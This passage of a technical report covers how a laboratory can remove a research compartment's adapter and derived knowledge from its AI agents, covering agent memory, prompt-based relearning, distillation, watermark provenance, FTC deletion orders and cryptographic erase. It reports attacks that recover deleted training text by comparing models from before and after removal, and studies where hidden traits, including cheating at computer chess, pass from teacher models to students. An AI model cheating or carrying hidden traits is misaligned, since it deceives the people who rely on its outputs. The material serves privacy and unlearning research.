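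Activated LoRA, a newer kind of adapter, takes effect only from a certain point in the prompt. Before that point, the base model and the adapted model compute the same keys and values, and *Efficient Multi-Adapter Serving via Activated LoRA Cache Reuse* (2025) extends vLLM to share them. These shared keys and values can safely remain in the cache after the adapter is deleted, because the server computed them without it.

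### Agents that are still running

An agent's session contains more than its cache. Long-running agents summarise older parts of the conversation, write plans and save notes. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, studied how to make a running agent forget one piece of information, such as a password that someone pasted by accident. They describe the session as a series of states:

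R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

Here R_t is everything in the agent's working state after step t, o_t is what the agent receives at that step, and F is the model together with the software around it. If a secret arrives at step τ of a session with T steps, the states before step τ don't depend on it. Every state from step τ on may depend on it, because the agent reads its full state at each step. To forget the secret exactly, the system has to restore the state after step τ − 1 and repeat the last T − τ + 1 steps without the secret. If the secret arrives at step 80 of 100, the system has to repeat 21 steps.

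Yao and colleagues tested this and several simpler methods in 280 scripted sessions on three sets of tasks, mainly with an 8-billion-weight model. The next table shows how often the secret still appeared in the agent's answers, tool commands or saved notes. The last column covers a smaller sample, in which they asked about the secret in six ways and counted a leak if the agent revealed it in response to any of them.

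| What the operator did | LongMemEval (personal facts) | ToolSandbox (results from tools) | AgentDojo (office and banking tasks) | Six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Deleted the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | not reported |
| Told the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| Removed the source but kept summaries and plans | 84% | 94% | 39% | 73% to 97% |
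| Repeated the session without the secret | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the secret was already in the rest of the session. Telling the agent to forget the secret seemed to work on the AgentDojo tasks, but only because the ordinary question in those tasks was not about the secret. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget often recovered it.

Even after the secret's own entries were removed from the attention cache, the secret still leaked in 13% to 93% of sessions, depending on the tasks, because the model had used it to compute the entries that followed. Repeating the session from the right point stopped every leak and required recomputing about one-ninth as many tokens as starting over.

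Another experiment measured influence that doesn't appear in what an agent writes. The agent had to choose between two similar providers after the user withdrew an earlier preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the source was removed but the summaries were kept, the agent avoided it 80% of the time and never mentioned the reason. Similarly, one of C's agents could keep choosing C's settings for an experiment without writing down C's method.

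Yao and colleagues' shortcut won't help the laboratory much, because C's adapter influenced the agents' sessions from the first step. With τ equal to 1, T − τ + 1 is T, so the whole session must be discarded. Repeating the session with the base model would not be exact if a person took part, because the researcher would have asked different questions after receiving different answers. The laboratory should end every session that used C's adapter and start new ones from clean files.

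### What agents wrote down for later

Notes that an agent saves during a session remain after the session ends. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) finds that an agent can regain removed information from the model's weights, from its own memory or through its tools. Deleting the adapter removes the information only from the weights. An agent on a clean base model can still read an old note, or follow a link in that note to a shared folder.

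Deleting notes reliably is difficult for current systems. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six agent memory systems on requests to forget particular information. Each conversation had a second version without the request, so a system could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. They checked whether the information was gone, whether unrelated memories survived and whether attacks could still extract it. They describe the results as negative and call forgetting on request an open challenge.

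Agents turn notes into other notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring back information that seemed to have been deleted. Even if a search no longer finds the deleted record, an agent may still answer correctly from other material, so *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the claim that the record can't be found separately from the claim that the agent can't give the answer.

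*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) records which memories each summary or conclusion came from, so deleting a memory also removes what the agent derived from it. A blocklist of identifiers stops the system from retrieving the deleted memory again. The system keeps items that were also derived from other memories. That works for a fact with two independent sources, but a summary that mixes A's results with C's method would need rewriting.

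Another safeguard checks new notes before the agent saves them. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a set of tests for what persists in agents after a deletion, describes a filter that searches new text for exact forbidden strings. The filter could stop an agent from saving C's project name again, but it would miss a paraphrase of C's method. Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in their sessions, where the agents' summaries reworded the secret.

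### How a note brings the knowledge back

A language model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the word "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge by this route. If M is the model before removal, M' is the model after it and x is a question about the removed subject, then a suitable text c in the prompt can make

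M'(c + x) ≈ M(x)

In one example, a model has learned the concepts of ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping. It classifies an animal with ears, eyes and a tail as a cat, and a big striped cat as a tiger. A developer removes every trace of tigers from the training data, but the model still has the concepts "big" and "striped" because it uses them to recognise zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again.

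Research methods often share ideas. Suppose C's method sorts training documents by a new kind of score and changes the learning rate after each group. A base model trained on public research already contains knowledge of scores, sorting and learning rates, so a three-sentence note can supply the rest of the method. To prevent this by removing knowledge, the laboratory would have to remove ideas that A's and B's agents also need.

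Shumailov and colleagues' argument is conceptual and has no experiments behind it, and how far it applies depends on the secret. A short idea fits into any prompt, but an agent would need a retrieval index to draw on the practical knowledge in all of C's documents. Even with a good description, the model has to carry out the method, which Epoch AI's agents often failed to do.

This is consistent with exact removal, because a model never trained on C's documents would give the same answers with the note in its prompt. So if the base model explains C's method after reading an old report, its weights may contain nothing learned from those documents, and deleting the report solves the problem.

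Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a refusal can reveal to an attacker what is forbidden. The laboratory would also have another copy of C's method to protect, because a filter needs a description of the method to recognise it in any wording.

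### Comparing the system before and after a deletion

Some logs record each token's probability as well as the answer, which can help an attacker. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who saved a model's weights or output probabilities before an exact removal can sometimes extract more of the removed text by comparing them with the new model's than by using the old model alone.

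The experiments used two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on news articles, fictitious authors and biology papers. To remove the influence of a tenth of each dataset exactly, the pretrained model was fine-tuned afresh on the other nine tenths. The attacker knew the beginning of each removed passage, or the question for the data on fictitious authors, and tried to reproduce the rest word for word. The versions of a model before and after removal differed only in whether they had been trained on the removed text, so differences between their predictions gave clues to that text. A further test used synthetic patient records, and the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth.

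| Removed data | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Fictitious authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Fictitious authors, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
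| Patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new model alone revealed almost nothing, as it should after exact removal. Having both models roughly doubled the attacker's success in some cases. The benefit shrank the more often the old model had trained on the data, and was much smaller when that model had already memorised a lot.

Two possible defences worked poorly. Training the new model on additional unrelated text, up to ten times the amount the developer had removed, lowered the success rate only slightly. Adding random noise during training could cancel most of the advantage, but only at levels that left the model hardly better on the retain set than before fine-tuning.

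Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related leak in their small image classifiers, but their attacker already had candidate records and only wanted to know which ones the owner had deleted. When the owner deleted records in batches, an attacker with both the old and new models scored 0.89 to 0.98 (chance is 0.5) across several datasets and image-processing networks. In one of these settings, the score for a single deleted record was 0.9998. The change in these classifiers' weights is exactly a sum with one term for each deleted record, so a single deletion leaves a very clear trace.

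The experiments used deliberately overfitted classifiers, which makes the leak larger, and included no language models, so the scores can't be applied to the laboratory. Returning only labels, without confidence scores, reduced the attack's success almost to chance on one dataset but not on another.

#### When the difference is one whole adapter

For compartment C, the old system is the base model with C's adapter, and the new system is the base model alone. Someone who kept the old weights therefore has C's knowledge without comparing the two systems, although a comparison might help them extract exact passages.

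In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the removal created a second model that the attacker could compare with the first. Deleting an adapter doesn't create a new model, because the base model already existed. Anyone who could get output probabilities from both C's agents and the base model could have compared them on any day of the six months. Closing C doesn't add to this risk, but restricting those probabilities only when C closes would be too late.

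The comparison may also be more precise for an adapter. Retraining can change every weight a little, but a frozen base is identical in both systems, so any difference in their predictions comes from C's adapter. In the AdapterSwap experiment, the models predicted a website's text far worse without the right adapter. If the gap were anywhere near that large, an attacker with a copy of a memo could easily test whether C's adapter had learned it.

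If C stays open and only the partner's 20 documents must be removed, this is much closer to Wu and colleagues' experiments. Only the old adapter learned from those documents, so comparing it with the new one could help reveal them. The laboratory should delete the old adapter as soon as the new one is ready and avoid running the two side by side. It should also delete any saved output probabilities from the old adapter, and return only text to users who don't need the probabilities.

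### Sorting compartment C's files

The laboratory can start with its session records. If they show when each agent had C's adapter loaded, the laboratory can treat every file written in those sessions as C's material until someone checks it. This follows Yao and colleagues' rule that nothing after the secret's arrival is clean by default. The approach will flag many harmless files, such as a script that only renames folders, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise C's ideas in unfamiliar words.

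If C is closing because the project has ended, the laboratory may want to keep the results in an encrypted archive that agents cannot search. If a partner has demanded the destruction of everything made from the partner's documents, the laboratory must delete the archive too. In either case, it should remove C's passages from shared retrieval indexes, empty the response store and delete C's notes from the agents' memory.

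If an engineer copied C's settings into the shared training code, restoring an older version could undo months of unrelated work, so someone who knows the method has to find and replace the relevant lines. Mixed reports need the same care, and writing a new version from A's own results is safer than deleting C's codewords from the old one.

To check the result, the laboratory can have someone cleared for C ask the base model the same questions about the secret method twice, with and without access to the files that other teams' agents can read. If the model gives the secret details only when it has the files, at least one file still contains them, and a record of what the model retrieved shows where to look. *AfterDeleteBench* attributes a similar method to Raeesi and Roed, who kept a model fixed and changed only its external database to separate what came from the weights from what came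 through retrieval.

The questions and answers from this test contain C's secrets too, so they belong with C's files. The laboratory also has to find out whether anyone trained another model on the saved answers, because deleting them does not remove what that model learned.

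## Models distilled from the compartment

One of the laboratory's teams trained another model on saved answers from C's agents. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student has its own weights, so deleting C's adapter doesn't change it.

In the toy model, where training means averaging, C's agents answer 16. A student trained only on those answers becomes 16 and stays there after the laboratory deletes C's adapter. If half of the answers came from A's agents, who answer 13, the student is 14.5. Without C it would have been 13. In the earlier notation,

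student = Train(student's base, answers from the base with P_C)

The documents D_C shaped the adapter P_C, which shaped the answers used to train the student. The student therefore depends on D_C even if its training data included none of C's documents.

Distillation comes in two forms. Hard distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. Soft distillation trains it on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, usually by minimising

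sum over tokens v of p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token. Text shows the student one chosen token at a time, while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher found each of the others.

### Distillation that nobody planned

The team that built the smaller model knew it was distilling C's agents. Other teams can do the same thing without calling it distillation, for example by asking C's agents to write practice problems for a different model.

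The compartment's knowledge can also spread through records of agents' work, because developers train new agents on transcripts of successful tasks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) deliberately transfers knowledge this way. Its prompt includes a secret list of tool calls that solved the task, an instruction not to mention the list, and an explanation that the agent's reasoning will train future agents who lack the list. C's agents similarly solve tasks with knowledge that later agents should not have.

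How a secret appears in a transcript affects what the student learns. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted secrets in fine-tuning data at OpenAI. When the input already contained the secret, models learned to copy it from the input but could fail to recall it when the input no longer contained it, even after many repetitions. When training made the model predict the secret from the surrounding text, later recall could become reliable. Distillation is therefore a greater risk when the knowledge is in an adapter than when it is in the prompt. An agent that quotes a report from its prompt mostly teaches the student to copy, but C's agents produce the method from their weights, so the student has to learn to predict it.

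A model can also pass on traits by grading another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each given a single score by a judge model, still picked up a hidden trait of the judge. If one of C's agents graded the work of A's agents during reinforcement learning, A's adapter may depend on C even if it was never trained on text that C's agent wrote.

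The largest student model may be the laboratory's next base model. If the laboratory trains it on 8, 12 and an answer of 16 saved in last year's logs, the new base is 12, the same as if C's original document had been in the training data.

### What the student learns from the teacher's answers

A student may memorise passages of the teacher's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to reproduce its training data exposes every student to it, especially in hard distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues trained a large teacher on a million web texts, then trained two smaller models on the same texts, one in the ordinary way and one by soft distillation. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The table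 shows how many texts per 10,000 each model had memorised.

| Model family | Teacher | Small model, ordinary training | Small model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| OLMo-2 | 890 | 40 | 9 |
| Qwen-3 | 345 | 86 | 26 |

In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the ordinary small model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many such texts as soft distillation.

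These figures are less reassuring for the laboratory than they look, because the student kept much of the skill even though it lost the exact wording. In the OLMo-2 family, distillation closed almost 90% of the gap in prediction error between the ordinary small model and the teacher. C's secret is a method, and a student could learn to use it without being able to recite any memo that describes it. The experiment also gave the student the original texts, so it doesn't show how much a student learns from a teacher's answers alone. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found more inheritance. Its student had memorised the same number of tokens as the teacher for 11.35% of the private samples, although for some of those samples that may be only a few tokens.

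In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA on private records, had it write new ones, and gave an attacker only the new text. Given one planted record that the model had trained on and one that it had not, the attacker ranked the trained-on record higher 71% of the time for film reviews and 66% for news, where guessing gives 50%. A record had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the new text as through the model itself. Strange strings rarely leaked into the new text, even when the model had memorised them, because they don't fit into ordinary answers. By the same logic, a password in C's documents is less likely to reach a student than a training recipe that C's agents explain every day.

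#### Facts inside the probabilities

Soft distillation can pass on facts that never appear in the teacher's outputs. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random labels. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Because the labels were random, no pattern could predict the held-out ones, and guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

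| Share of sequences the student trained on | Correct labels on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

A small linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A student is trained on two of the teacher's outputs, 1 for the input (1, 1) and 3 for (1, −1). Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 fit both, so a student that fits them also reproduces the teacher's output for every other input, including any the teacher memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová don't prove an equivalent result for language models, and their GPT-2 students never recovered everything. The students also had the same architecture as the teacher and were trained on its probabilities for all 1,000 labels. In smaller networks, removing the lowest probabilities made the students worse, so giving students only the highest few might prevent much of the leak.

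### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Those students trained on questions of the same kind as the ones they later answered. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025, is stranger because the training data seem unrelated to what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

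Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument starts from shared weights θ and a teacher at θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change. For one of C's agents, Δ is the adapter's BA. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that says how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ, and a training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

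η · (g(x)·Δ) · g(x)

where η is the learning rate. The product of this step with Δ is η(g(x)·Δ)², which can't be negative. A small step on any subject therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or sideways, but never backwards.

A step in that direction may copy only part of the teacher's change. If Δ is (3, 4), g(x) is (1, 0) and η is 1, the step is (3, 0). The student gets the teacher's full change to the first weight but none of the change to the second, because this input doesn't involve the second weight. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its outputs respond differently to weight changes and the argument no longer holds.

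#### How much a shared start matters

Experiments support the argument for text, though not as a strict condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on number lists from teacher models that preferred a certain animal. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control student, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

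| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

With soft distillation, the advantage of a shared starting point largely disappeared, and the preference transferred from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the training targets included the teacher's probabilities for animal names, and removing those names from the training objective sharply reduced the transfer. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Learning Through Noise* that transfer does not require a closely matched starting point.

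The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of answers when given its training system prompt, but in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Transfer peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank and vanished with full fine-tuning, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. That goes too far, because Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. This laboratory uses LoRA, so the dispute matters little here.

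#### From favourite animals to skills

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex things can pass from a teacher model to a student. In each experiment, teacher and student came from the same model, and the researchers removed anything related to the task from the training data.

| What the teacher could do | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
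|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a random neural network (variation explained) | Word lists and general answers, with probabilities | 92% | 38% | 27% for the best straight-line formula |
| Count letters | 11,000 general answers, text only | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answer in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number lists, with probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for male names |
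| Cheat at computer chess | 100,000 number lists, with probabilities | 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The student learned less from text alone. It learned nothing useful about the random network beyond the format of the answers, and it needed 4.5 million number lists to learn some of the French rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from a different model family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

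These studies show preferences, habits and skills passing through unrelated data, but none shows this for a factual secret, such as the contents of a document. The random network comes closest, because its 420 weights are arbitrary information the student could not have known, but the student learned only a rough version of the network from about 260,000 examples with probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová's student models did learn arbitrary facts, though from closely related questions.

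So the laboratory has more reason to worry about answers that openly describe C's method than about a hidden code in spreadsheets from C's agents. But filtering out every mention of the method can't make a student independent of C. Even careful rewording may not be enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated sentences without changing their meaning, and two of the five preferences tested still passed strongly to the student.

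### Distillation after unlearning

A model can also retain knowledge after it is distilled to imitate a model that lacks it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 100 million weights trained on English and Korean. They trained it to imitate a second model that had never been trained on Korean, until their outputs were almost identical. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the second, which showed that its weights still held knowledge of Korean that had not appeared in its outputs.

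By contrast, a student that started from fresh random weights and had the same imitation training learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. Relearning was still slower when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model instead of an ideal one, and the researchers saw a similar pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. But the teacher has to be good. Distillation helped less with RMU, which left the arithmetic teacher with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to keep.

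This fits with subliminal learning once we separate what the teacher shows from what the student already has.

| Teacher | Student's starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge | Same as the teacher's | The student learns from the answers, and may pick up traits from unrelated ones |
| Uses the knowledge | Fresh | The student learns what the answers contain |
| Unlearned | The original model's | The student copies the suppression and keeps the hidden knowledge |
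| Unlearned | Fresh | The student copies the suppression and has little hidden knowledge |

Distilling C's knowledge into a fresh network therefore does not remove the method, because C's agents use it openly and the student learns it from them. Distillation is useful for removing the early notes in the base model, because the laboratory can suppress those notes before distilling.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

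(1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 produces a fresh network. More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which helps a laboratory that can find only some of C's early notes.

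The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a realistic model. When the subjects to be forgotten were hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the method slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the small amount of repair training, which used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining. Even a full repair would not make the removal of C's early notes exact, because the teacher learned from the notes and its outputs still depend on them.

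### Exact removal along a chain of models

Exact removal has to trace the data's influence from each teacher to each student. SISA makes exact removal possible with little compute in a single system because, as Bourtoule and colleagues put it, no information flows between models trained on different shards. Ordinary distillation breaks that separation. According to *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025), if every part of a sharded student learns from the combined outputs of the whole teacher, each part depends on all of the teacher's data. Deleting one document then means retraining the entire student.

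The paper's remedy is to let each part of the teacher teach only a few parts of the student. Suppose the teacher and student each have ten parts. Under ordinary distillation, removing one document means retraining one part of the teacher and all ten parts of the student. If each part of the teacher teaches only one part of the student, the developer retrains two parts instead of eleven.

Distillation can also create new links between shards during removal. *IDSISA* (2026) speeds up the retraining of a damaged shard by using the untouched shards as teachers. When the researchers removed the 5,000 cat pictures from an image dataset, they retrained two or three shards, using the other seven or eight as teachers. This took 10 to 20 passes through the data, compared with more than 50 for full retraining. The basic procedure is exact only for the first deletion, because once shard 2 has been used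 to retrain shard 1, a later deletion from shard 2 also affects shard 1. The developer has to keep track of these links.

The simplest design for a laboratory that uses adapters is to give the smaller model its own frozen base and distil each compartment into a separate student adapter. When compartment C closes, the laboratory deletes both adapters for C, the teacher's and the student's. The conditions for exact deletion apply to both models, so the teacher's answers from C must not have influenced the small base or any other student adapter.

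### Finding a model's ancestors

If nobody recorded what a student trained on, the laboratory can look for traces of the teacher. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares two models' outputs and infers descent if they agree more often than expected. The test can miss a heavily modified descendant or wrongly link independent models that happen to behave alike. More test questions reduce misses, and a stricter threshold reduces false alarms.

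This is of limited use for compartment C because all of the laboratory's models may descend from the same base, so a model's similarity to C's agents is weak evidence that it was distilled from them. A useful test has to compare the suspected student with control students that learned from the base or from A's agents.

Marking the teacher's text in advance gives clearer evidence. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) makes a model slightly prefer certain words in certain contexts, which leaves a statistical watermark. The researchers had the marked model write 40,000 passages and fine-tuned a different model, Llama-3-8B, on them, and this student picked up the watermark. But the test also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%, so the researchers recommend including such students when setting the threshold. Even at exactly 1%, a laboratory that tests 200 unrelated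 models should expect two false alarms. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) likewise reports a p-value for each suspect, the probability of seeing evidence at least that strong if the model had not trained on the marked text.

Without a watermark, the laboratory needs C's saved answers to check whether a student was trained on them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tried to identify a student's training questions without a copy of the teacher's answers. With a standard test, the scores for questions inside and outside the training set overlapped so much that the test could hardly distinguish them. The laboratory should therefore test suspected students before it destroys the saved answers.

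Before distilling anything important, a team can also run a trial to see how much would leak. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) plants artificial records in the private data, trains one model on that data and a second on text the first generates, and runs the same attack on both models. Comparing the results shows how much safer it is to release the text than the first model.

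### Orders to delete derived models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In its case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had improperly collected data from Facebook users, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the deletion of "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data (Mintz, 2024).

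The FTC's January 2021 settlement with the photo company Everalbum gave it ninety days to delete or destroy "Affected Work Product", which meant models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part using" improperly collected user data. A year later, under its new name Paravision, the company reported that it had done so. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes a similar case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The complaint alleged that its Kurbo app had collected children's personal information without parental consent, and the company had to delete the algorithms it made with that information.

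The words "in whole or in part" mean that mixing in other data does not exempt a model. The quoted definitions do not mention distillation. A student trained only on a teacher's answers arguably "originated in part" from the teacher's data, but it is less clear whether its developer was "using" that data. These orders bind only the companies concerned and deal with personal data, so a partner that wants its research documents removed from C would more likely rely on a contract. To avoid the same dispute over distillation, the contract could explicitly cover models trained on other models' outputs.

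The FTC may use this remedy less in future. Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March 2026 that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### Replacing the smaller model

The team must delete the laboratory's smaller model because they trained it on answers from C's agents. To replace it exactly, they return to the weights it had before distillation and distil again, using answers from the clean base or from adapters that pass the conditions for deletion. If only a tenth of the original answers came from C's agents, the team can keep the rest, provided that nobody used C's answers to decide which ones to keep. Continuing to train the existing smaller model on clean answers would be quicker, but, as with a merged model, C would still have influenced its weights.

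Choosing a student from another model family would weaken subliminal transfer, but C's answers would still explain the method in plain words, so the team can't keep them. For the next base model, the laboratory should leave out every transcript, grade and synthetic document from a session that used C's adapter, including harmless-looking ones. The laboratory also has to ask who used the smaller model while it was running, since its answers may already be in another team's training data.

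## Destroying the adapter and proving it

An auditor who asks whether compartment C is really gone is asking about three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory destroyed this adapter file | Encrypted copies that opened before the laboratory destroyed their key and don't open afterwards | Close to proof |
| No copy of it remains | A log of every time someone decrypted the adapter | As complete as the log |
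| Nothing else came from C's documents | Fingerprints, lineage records and repeated training runs | Close to proof for some files, but no help with files that nobody listed |

One claim can be true while another is false. The laboratory could destroy the original file while a copy remains on an engineer's laptop, or destroy every copy while a merged model still contains C's knowledge.

### Where the copies are

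Training software regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash, and the late checkpoints contain almost everything in the finished adapter. They usually also include the optimizer state. In Adam, a common training algorithm, this is two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. X estimates 8 bytes per weight for this state, so each checkpoint of C's adapter would hold 134 megabytes of it and 34 megabytes of weights, and twenty checkpoints would take up about 3.4 gigabytes. The averages are much harder to use than the weights, but they come from C's documents, so the laboratory should delete them too.

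Some of X's tools for exact removal create further copies. One stores the change from each recent training step so that a developer can undo it, but someone with an older checkpoint could add those changes back to rebuild the adapter. Another, a searchable index for finding near-copies of documents, would contain entries for C's documents.

Backup systems may keep old versions of the adapter file for months. Every server that runs C's agents has the adapter in memory, and a crash can write that memory to disk. Engineers may have downloaded the file to test something, or packed it into a software image that other machines then copied.

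Even on a disk the laboratory controls, deleting a file may leave its contents in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) explain in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that flash drives move data around and keep spare space that ordinary commands can't reach. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but the user can access only 900, so overwriting all 900 could miss an old copy in the remainder.

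### Destroying the key

The laboratory can avoid hunting for most of these copies if it encrypts the adapter from the start.

1. Before training, a key service generates a random 256-bit data key for C's adapter. It encrypts ("wraps") this key with a second key that only C uses.
2. The training program encrypts every checkpoint and optimizer file before writing it to disk, so backups copy only encrypted files.
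3. When a server needs the adapter, the key service unwraps the data key and the server decrypts the adapter in memory.
4. When C closes, the laboratory shuts down those servers and destroys the wrapping key and every unwrapped copy of the data key.

Nobody can then open the encrypted copies, wherever they are. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to guess.

This method is called cryptographic erase. SP 800-88 is guidance on wiping storage published by NIST, the US standards agency. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft of Revision 2 describes three levels. "Clear" protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface, "purge" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and "destroy" also makes the device unusable. Cryptographic erase can count as a purge, and it typically takes a fraction of a second.

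Destroying the encryption key may be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drives. It also helps when several owners share one drive, because each can have a separate key. The same applies to the laboratory's compartments if A, B and C share storage.

Under the draft, an owner who uses cryptographic erase must have encrypted all the data before storing it, must know where the keys are, and must destroy every copy of them. The draft advises against relying on the method if sensitive data was stored unencrypted first, or if nobody knows whether it was. It also urges caution about keys that software keeps in ordinary files, and keys that someone has backed up or deposited with a third party. The final version, published in September 2025, lists a clarification of when owners may use externally managed keys among its changes (NIST, 2025).

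The next table applies these conditions to C's adapter.

| What happened | What survives the destruction of C's key |
|---|---|
| The laboratory started encrypting in C's second month | Unencrypted data from the first month, perhaps in parts of a drive that nobody can overwrite |
| A backup of the key service still contains the key | Every encrypted copy, because the restored key opens them all |
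| A, B and C share one wrapping key, which the laboratory keeps for A and B | Any old copy of C's wrapped data key, which the shared key can unwrap |
| A server still has the adapter loaded | A readable copy in memory |
| A team merged the adapter into another model | The merged model, which C's key never protected |

The last two rows describe the main weakness for a working compartment. A server has to decrypt an adapter to use it, and destroying the key afterwards does not affect copies that are already decrypted.

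#### What a certificate of destruction covers

Chandramouli and Hibbard separate verification, which checks that the erasing tool finished without errors, from validation, which determines whether the target data can still be accessed. A tool can finish without errors and still erase too little. They also recommend a certificate for each device that records its serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result.

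But if the organisation did not track its devices from the beginning, the certificates show only that it wiped particular devices, not whether it missed others. The guidance is written for organisations that already know where their sensitive information is, whereas for compartment C, most of the work is finding that information.

An auditor can test the destruction of the key directly. Before the key is destroyed, the auditor picks some backups at random and checks that C's key opens them and that their contents match the adapter's recorded fingerprint. Afterwards, the auditor asks the key service to open the same backups, and the request should fail. Without the earlier check, the laboratory could destroy an unrelated key and present the failure as proof. The test can't rule out that someone copied the key elsewhere, so it is stronger if the key service runs on hardware that never releases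 the wrapping key.

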